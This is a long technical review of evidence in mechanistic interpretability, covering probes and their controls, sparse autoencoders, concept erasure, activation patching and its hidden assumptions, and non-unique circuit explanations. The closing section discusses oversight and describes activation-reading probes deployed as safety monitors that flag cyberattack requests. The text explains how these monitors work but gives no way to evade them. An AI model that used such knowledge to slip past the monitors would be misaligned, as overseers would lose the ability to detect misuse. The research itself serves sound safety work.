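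The gradient at the recorded value doesn't show whether the effect stays linear along the rest of the path, so an analyst has to check the estimates against some real patches. Patching the highest-ranked components exposes overestimates but not the components whose effects the gradient underestimated. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. If the components' effects roughly add up, this gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect the gradient missed.

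## Reading concepts from activations

Gradients and patches apply to heads and neurons, but no equation in the network computes a concept such as truthfulness or sentiment, so researchers who look for one have to start from labelled examples. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

and predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive. Training chooses w and b to fit the labels, which takes only ordinary forward passes.

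Researchers have used successful probes to support three different claims:

- The concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activation.
- The layer *represents* the concept if the network itself has computed it, in a form that later layers could read directly. (Definitions of this term vary more than the other two.)
- The model *uses* the concept if changing that part of the activation would change the output.

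A toy network shows how each claim can hold without the next. It takes two bits, x1 and x2, and one layer holds h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. A probe with its own hidden layer can decode x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when the bits differ, perfectly even though the network never computed it, because the probe computes XOR from h1 and h2. (A linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right.) If the layer also holds h3 = x1 XOR x2 and the network outputs h1, the layer represents XOR, but overwriting h3 doesn't change the output. If the network outputs h3 instead, it uses XOR. As with networks A and B, no probe on that layer can distinguish these last two versions.

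### Controls that need no intervention

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

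| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing probes by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

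However, a high score on random tags comes partly from the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the control assumes the activations contain no information about the random labels. But each label depends on the word's identity, which activations usually preserve. The paper's probing method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

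The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a patch with a given hidden state would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

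Neither kind of control shows whether training put the concept there. To find out, one can train the same probe on copies of the network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this comparison into a significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

The comparison used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

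Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Another test probed Pythia-160M for the locations of places and compared it with a version that kept the trained token encodings but randomised everything after them. The encodings alone held some geographical information, but by the final layers the probes did clearly better on the trained model.

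A random network preserves information about its input, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". Passing the test shows that the words and the architecture alone don't account for the probe's success. Failing it doesn't show that the trained model ignores sentiment, because the model may use the same information about individual words. With only 20 comparisons, the test can also miss real differences.

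A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept, which new data can expose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A researcher can test the probe on text where the two are not correlated, just as edited images separated colour from shape in the digit classifiers. This test rules out only shortcuts that rely on correlations the new data break. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes for syntax failed to generalise.

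The unit h3 in the toy network could pass all these tests even when the output ignores it.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted social emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other common methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

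Correcting for the number of tests was enough to fix the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues think that interpretability needs more than this, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well. They propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first specifies a set of causal questions about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error:

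L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation achieves this minimum. An interpretability method is then an estimator, and its results should come with a measure of uncertainty, such as the set of explanations that the data can't exclude.

For networks A and B from the section on the causal hierarchy, the explanations "the output copies h1" and "the output copies h2" both have zero error on questions about ordinary runs. If we add one question about patching h1, only one of them still has zero error. More recordings would narrow the confidence interval around a probe's accuracy but would not reduce this ambiguity. The proposal is therefore most useful when the reported uncertainty covers the competing explanations as well as the probe's accuracy.

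The comparison with the salmon works less well for some of the methods that Méloux and colleagues list. A random network also has structural equations, and patching one of its heads has a real effect, which they accept is identifiable. It is a false discovery to conclude that a random network has learned a concept, but an explanation that only describes what a component does may be true. Méloux and colleagues also call beating a random network "a very low bar".

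### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It works like a transcoder, except that it reconstructs the activation h that it receives instead of an MLP's output:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

Here f lists how active each feature is, σ keeps these values at or above zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. S penalises having many active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

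Different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. It could also learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both sets reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

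One study compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no match in the 768-feature autoencoder, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so these features carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed.

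Larger autoencoders also combined concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

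Autoencoders of the same size agreed much better, with 94% of features matching. This shows that the procedure is stable, but two autoencoders with the same penalty would also agree on the nine coloured shapes. According to Joshi and colleagues, the evidence supports a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well.

### What observation alone can identify

Causal representation learning is the study of when the variables that produced a set of data can be recovered from the data. Joshi and colleagues start from the field's best-known negative result, that this is impossible without labels unless one assumes additional structure.

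A small case shows why. Suppose that activations depend on two numbers, the sentiment s of a text and its topic t (say, how much it is about sport), which vary independently and each follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

The variables u and v also vary independently and follow standard normal distributions. A description of the activations in terms of u and v fits exactly as well as one in terms of s and t, no matter how much text the researcher collects.

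Pairs of texts can supply the missing structure. If two texts differ only in sentiment, by 1, then s changes by 1 and t stays the same, but u and v each change by about 0.71. A method that looks for the description with the fewest changes will choose s and t. Sparse shift autoencoders use paired texts this way, without being told which concepts changed or how many there are. Joshi and colleagues report that if the changes are diverse enough, the method is guaranteed to recover the concepts that varied, up to order and scale. For example, it might return topic first and sentiment second, with sentiment multiplied by −2. Someone still has to work out which concept is which, and a concept that never varied won't appear.

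Sentiment and topic are hard to separate when they always change together in the collection. If both rise or fall by the same amount in every pair, then u changes each time and v never does. The sparsest description has one concept, u, which is neither sentiment nor topic. Collecting more pairs of this kind can't help, for the same reason that more recordings couldn't separate h1 from h2 in the toy networks. A researcher who can write new texts could separate the two by changing the sentiment and keeping the topic. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet.

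Even with the right pairs, the guarantee covers only which concepts the activations carry. Whether the model uses them depends on the later layers.

### Erasing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a concept from BERT's final activations to test directly whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for the concept, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Accuracy started at 94% because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

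| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
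| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well (always guessing the more common label would score about 59%), yet erasing them did not harm the model's word predictions. So the model doesn't use this decodable information, at least in the step from the final activations to the predicted word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few to conclude much from this.

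The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and for two of them deleting random directions did more damage than erasure. The paper then tried a more precise method that deletes one direction per label. Erasing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and lowered word prediction to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT therefore uses this information, but much less than the original fall to 7.1% suggested.

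Deleting too little is also a risk, since the concept may remain in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the model needs a concept.

### Where reading and intervening disagree

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a token and what affects the output. They studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token that collects information for the prediction. In the final layers, a linear probe could decode the count from a single object's token more than 90% of the time, but patching that token had no effect. This may partly follow from the architecture, because no information moves between tokens after the last attention layer.

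In the middle layers, probes decoded the count from object tokens much less accurately. But patching one object's token from an image with two objects into an image with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2. A linear probe may miss information encoded nonlinearly, so its failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. The tokens may also carry less than an exact count, because in images with three or four objects the patches changed the answer but didn't reliably restore the correct total.

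Probes can still narrow the search for which layers to intervene on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe along one direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15. Interventions along the same direction had their largest effect at layer 5, though the probe results had not singled out that layer.

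Even when a probe works, its weights are a poor guide to which features affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a truth probe on it. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by the gradient of the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only by alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

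The shared features had already passed a gradient test, so their larger effect isn't surprising. A more informative comparison is between two ways of choosing features for the probe. Ablating the 16 that aligned best with it flipped 6.1% of answers, while ablating the top 16 by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. Choosing the second set required no intervention on the model, so recorded activations closed part of the gap, although it took ablations to show this.

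### Latent reasoning models

Some models reason in vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of written steps, and feed these vectors back into themselves before answering. Earlier researchers had found readable patterns in the latent thoughts of two such models. In Coconut, which solved puzzles about routes through a graph, probability seemed to spread over several routes and then settle on the right one, as in a systematic search. In CODI, which did arithmetic, researchers could decode the thoughts into intermediate results.

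Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, along with a control trained on Coconut's schedule but with fixed learned tokens in place of thoughts. The control showed the same search pattern on the graph puzzles, and its decoded tokens matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did. So neither pattern is evidence that feeding thoughts back produces the reasoning. The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

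| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's search pattern appeared on the task where the model could still answer without its thoughts. Other parts of the model might have compensated for removing the thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from one prompt into a run on another. This recovered almost none of the original answer on the graph puzzles, but on arithmetic, patching all of Coconut's or CODI's thoughts together recovered much of it. Amplifying certain directions in the thoughts could still change answers on the graph puzzles. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. However,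 strong amplification shows only that thoughts can affect the answer, not that they normally do.

Written reasoning raises the same question. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the experimenters altered hidden states from which a probe could decode an answer. An exploratory swap often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. Their main steering test failed its validity check, so they drew no causal conclusion from it.

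### Function vectors and concept vectors

Reading can also find something that patching misses. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for heads that handle relations such as "opposite of" or "plural of". They used seven relations, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They then ranked the heads of four language models (7 to 72 billion parameters) in two ways.

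One ranking came from patching: the experimenters scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced a head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The other ranking used only recorded activations, and scored a head highly if it produced similar outputs for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. The top five heads in the two rankings didn't overlap in any of the models, and the top 20 shared at most four.

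Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a function vector if the heads were chosen by patching, or a concept vector if they were chosen by reading activations. Either vector can then be added to the residual stream on a new prompt. One test used a prompt on which Llama 3.1 70B would normally translate "salty" into French, and tried to make it give the opposite instead. When the vectors came from open questions in English, the function vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points and the concept vector raised it by 49. When they came from multiple-choice prompts, the concept vector still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points, but the function vector mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

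The heads found by reading activations therefore carry a more general version of the relation, and later layers respond to it when someone adds it. That doesn't show that the model relies on those heads in ordinary runs, and the patching results suggest that each contributes little. But the experimenters patched one head at a time, so several of these heads together could still matter.

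## What activation patching leaves undetermined

So far, patching has served as the standard for judging cheaper evidence. It has limits of its own, and not only because exact patching ranked the edges of one known circuit so poorly. Suppose a patch to head 9.9 restores the answer "Mary". This establishes that one particular edit changed the output on one pair of prompts. The claim that head 9.9 is how the model finds the name is about ordinary runs, in which nobody edits anything. Several assumptions connect the two:

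- *Completeness:* the components in the explanation cover every route from the prompt to the behaviour.
- *Exclusivity:* the patch doesn't open a route that is inactive in ordinary runs.
- *A sufficient metric:* the logit difference, or whatever else the researcher measures, reflects the behaviour in question.
- *Carry-over:* a component's effect stays the same when other components change.
- *Uniqueness:* no rival explanation passes the same tests.

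*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists completeness, exclusivity and a sufficient metric as the assumptions behind activation patching. Other researchers have examined carry-over and uniqueness.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Kadu and colleagues ask when an effect measured by patching one component carries over. Suppose component A outputs a, and component B reads it and outputs b = 2a. On the clean prompt, a is 1 and b is 2. Here are two possible rules for the model's output:

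additive rule: y = a + b

interacting rule: y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

If we patch A, the extra term is still zero because B recomputes and b still equals 2a. If we patch B, the term is also zero because a stays at 1. We therefore can't tell the rules apart by patching only A or only B, whatever value we insert, but we can by setting both.

| Run | a | b | y, additive rule | y, interacting rule |
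|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 3, B recomputes | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A to 3, hold B at 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

On the clean prompt, raising b from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the output under both rules. When a is 3, the same change adds 3 under the additive rule but 9 under the interacting rule. A researcher who measured B's effect on the clean prompt and assumed it held on other prompts could be badly wrong.

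Kadu and colleagues use the term "reachable states" for the states that an experiment visits. In this example, single patches reach only two lines in the plane of a and b, so they can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on those lines, just as ordinary runs couldn't distinguish network A from network B.

The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. If the connection is linear, single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined. Nonlinear connections leave less undetermined. In idealised two-component cases, single patches can miss a polynomial term through a normalisation step only if its degree is 5 or more, and they miss no polynomial term through a softmax.

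Connections in trained models aren't exactly linear, so single patches provide weak evidence about such interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. They worked out which interaction the connection would hide, then compared its mean square over the states that joint patches reached and over those that single patches reached. In 171 runs, it was more than ten times larger under joint patching. This shows how visible such an interaction would be, not that the models contain one, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data.

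To test for an interaction, they ran the missing combinations on the indirect-object circuit. They changed the output of an S-inhibition head, forced the output of a name mover to various values, and checked whether the name mover's effect on the logit difference stayed the same. In the median run, the root-mean-square change across the tested states was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A cubic model fitted to the single patches failed to predict this, with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction.

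A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts stayed within both size limits in all eight sentence templates. But most interactions involving the control heads, which have no known role in the task, were too small to separate from rounding error, so the planned comparison was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory. The result also leaves out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend, because a name mover with a forced output can't respond that way.

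### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Interactions can be much larger when everything that depends on the prompt changes, instead of one upstream head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this case by patching in both directions. The two directions can give different results, as they did for h1 under the earlier AND and OR rules. The interaction is the difference between them:

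interaction = (drop when the clean run loses the component's clean value) − (rise when the counterfactual run gains it)

This is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, and 0 if the output simply adds h1 and h2.

When the counterfactual prompt contains three unrelated names, patching head 9.9's clean output into the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the larger effect, so although both measurements are correct, neither can be called *the* effect of head 9.9.

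Ranking heads by patching in only one direction misses important ones. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or support those that do have almost no effect when the experimenter adds their clean outputs to a prompt without a repetition, yet all nine rank in the top 26 when the experimenter removes their outputs from the clean run. Four backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th when the experimenter adds their clean outputs, but between 15th and 128th when the experimenter removes them.

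How far the rankings diverge depends on the counterfactual prompt. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.919 when the two prompts swapped the names and 0.509 when the counterfactual used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the output responds linearly between the states involved. The interaction also tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

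Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers it by 1.44, but they shift the logits towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. In general, the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, too many for anyone to measure them all.

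### Patches that open their own route

Patches can create states that no prompt would produce, which isn't always a problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes how Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless departures, which don't affect behaviour, and departures that activate hidden pathways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a patch along a single direction can activate a hidden pathway.

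Their toy network has three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2 · h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h3. The output does not depend on h1. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is 0 on every input. Patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 replaces the sum h1 + h2 and leaves the difference h1 − h2 unchanged. On x = 1, the state (h1, h2, h3) is (1, 0, 1). Patching in the sum from the run on x = 5, which is 5, changes the state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 4 + 1 = 5, with 4 coming from h2 and 1 from h3.

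This is exactly the output for x = 5, although h3 still holds 1. The patch switched on h2, which is otherwise inactive, by using a difference in h1 that does not itself affect the output. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the direction carries x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a signal of which name comes first using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. An MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so its output matrix discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations. This leaves many directions like h1.

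| Patch, at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its discarded part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all the neurons in the layer transfers all its information about the order of the names, yet this shifted the output slightly toward the original answer. A learned direction in the same layer appeared to carry almost half the signal, but most of its effect depended on the part that the output matrix discards. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because it keeps most of its effect without the part that later components do not use.

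*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the researchers behind DAS, rejects the word "illusion". It interprets the 4.2% rate of switched answers as a failure to find anything and warns that the logit difference can fall by half without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one that shifts half of it matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection to the metric is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why part of a layer had a larger effect than the whole layer.

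Wu and colleagues also use the toy network to argue that the test for illusions would reject h3, the unit that carries x. Removing the part that the output ignores turns the h3 direction into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But patching a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives the full 5, so h3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because what remains of it points the same way, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's labels artificial, since rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction the genuine one.

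The more basic disagreement is about what the researcher wants to know. Wu and colleagues point out that activations normally vary along directions that later layers discard, and they see the effects of patches that use these directions as facts about how a network distributes information. The learned MLP direction gives an experimenter some control over the answer, but it is a poor account of how the model itself transmits name order, because the MLP layer passes on almost none of the change in order even when it receives all of it.

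Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions often have larger effects than the whole state that contains them. In six small models, directions learned by DAS had larger effects at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one two-dimensional example, one direction has an effect of 1.207, the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, and the whole state has an effect of 1.

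Standard DAS training keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions whose patching effect exceeds that of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. In the table, patching the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). An excess therefore shows that the measured effect is inflated, but not that the direction is wrong.

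### Several circuits and algorithms for one network

Even if a researcher could run every patch, several explanations might fit equally well, just as several sets of autoencoder features can. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

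"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. With each neuron interpreted as a logic gate, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. The paper also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that implemented them. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The other checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. For both algorithms, the paper found groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps so well that every intervention had the predicted effect, with 159 such matches in total.

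The circuit results are less troubling than they seem, because a subnetwork that can do the task alone isn't necessarily what the full network relies on. The results for algorithms are harder to dismiss, because those algorithms passed a test based on interventions.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, while training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently, but they think someone would have to show why.

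Matching an algorithm to a network also requires an alignment map, a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually choose linear maps, but causal abstraction, the theory behind this kind of matching, doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly speaking, such a map can compute the algorithm itself, just as a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR from h1 and h2 even if the network never does.

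### Replies to non-uniqueness

Allowing only simple maps, the obvious remedy, makes the result depend on an assumption about how models encode information. Sutter and colleagues add that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The inflated DAS effects show that linearity isn't enough either, because even a single linear direction can give an exaggerated picture of what a network does.

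Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, and two explanations conflict only if each is supposed to be the one true algorithm. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, so they suggest stricter criteria for those who do want a single answer. These criteria require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out as well.

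Different circuits may also be samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, a search method based on patching.

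The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and even repeated searches within one frequency band gave different results. But connections found in only one band generally helped in the others too. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, and patching activations between bands indicated that they were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many equivalent circuits, because small differences in the data determine which redundant connections it removes.

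To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six models where ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing. That result still doesn't cover differences at individual token positions or inside a component, such as the partly opposite signals that head 9.9 reads in different groups of indirect-object prompts. The study also answers only the question about circuits, so several algorithms could still describe the shared core equally well.

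### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind a causal claim, as economists do. Their two coders found no section on identification assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions.

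However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the coders were almost certain to find none. They also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

A separate audit of ten papers is more informative because its single coder searched the main texts. None of the ten had a section dedicated to assumptions, but six discussed some of theirs. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across the field.

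One proposal is that researchers state whether a claim is causal, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that the 26 heads cover every route to the answer. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the other 118 heads reduced the logit difference by 1.44, which is evidence against that assumption.

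## Which kinds of oversight can rest on cheap evidence

How much an unstated assumption matters depends on how the result will be used. An operator who wants to block requests for help with hacking needs only a score that rises when such a request arrives, not a complete circuit. An auditor who wants to rule out hidden misbehaviour has to know that nothing outside the circuit contributes to it. Oversight includes at least five tasks, and they need different evidence.

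| Task | What has to be true | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a behaviour | A score predicts the behaviour on the inputs the model will receive in use | Recorded activations, tested on such inputs |
| Explain one output | A component has a stated direct or total effect in that run | Activations and weights for a direct effect, usually an intervention for a total effect |
| Predict what an edit will do | The edit has the intended effect on the prompts where it will apply | The edit itself, tried on a sample of those prompts |
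| Choose where to look | Few of the components that matter rank low | Attribution or gradients, checked against some patches |
| Assure that nothing else matters | No other component has a sizeable effect, alone or in combination | A bound, a proof or joint interventions |

The tasks also differ in how precisely an analyst has to identify the variables inside a model. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier requires them only up to an affine transformation, which can stretch and mix the variables as long as no information is lost. Steering requires the right group of directions for a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires each variable separately. In the earlier example with sentiment s and topic t, a probe can read sentiment from the mixed variables u and v as easily as from s and t, since s = (u + v)/√2. But changing u while holding v fixed changes both the sentiment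 and the topic.

### Monitors that read activations

Detection is the least demanding task, because a correlation is enough as long as it holds. A monitor would work even if it read a unit that has no effect on the model's output.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Its results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also built production safeguards that combine linear probes with separate classifier models. Probes are appealing because they add little cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe, which for Gemini costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt.

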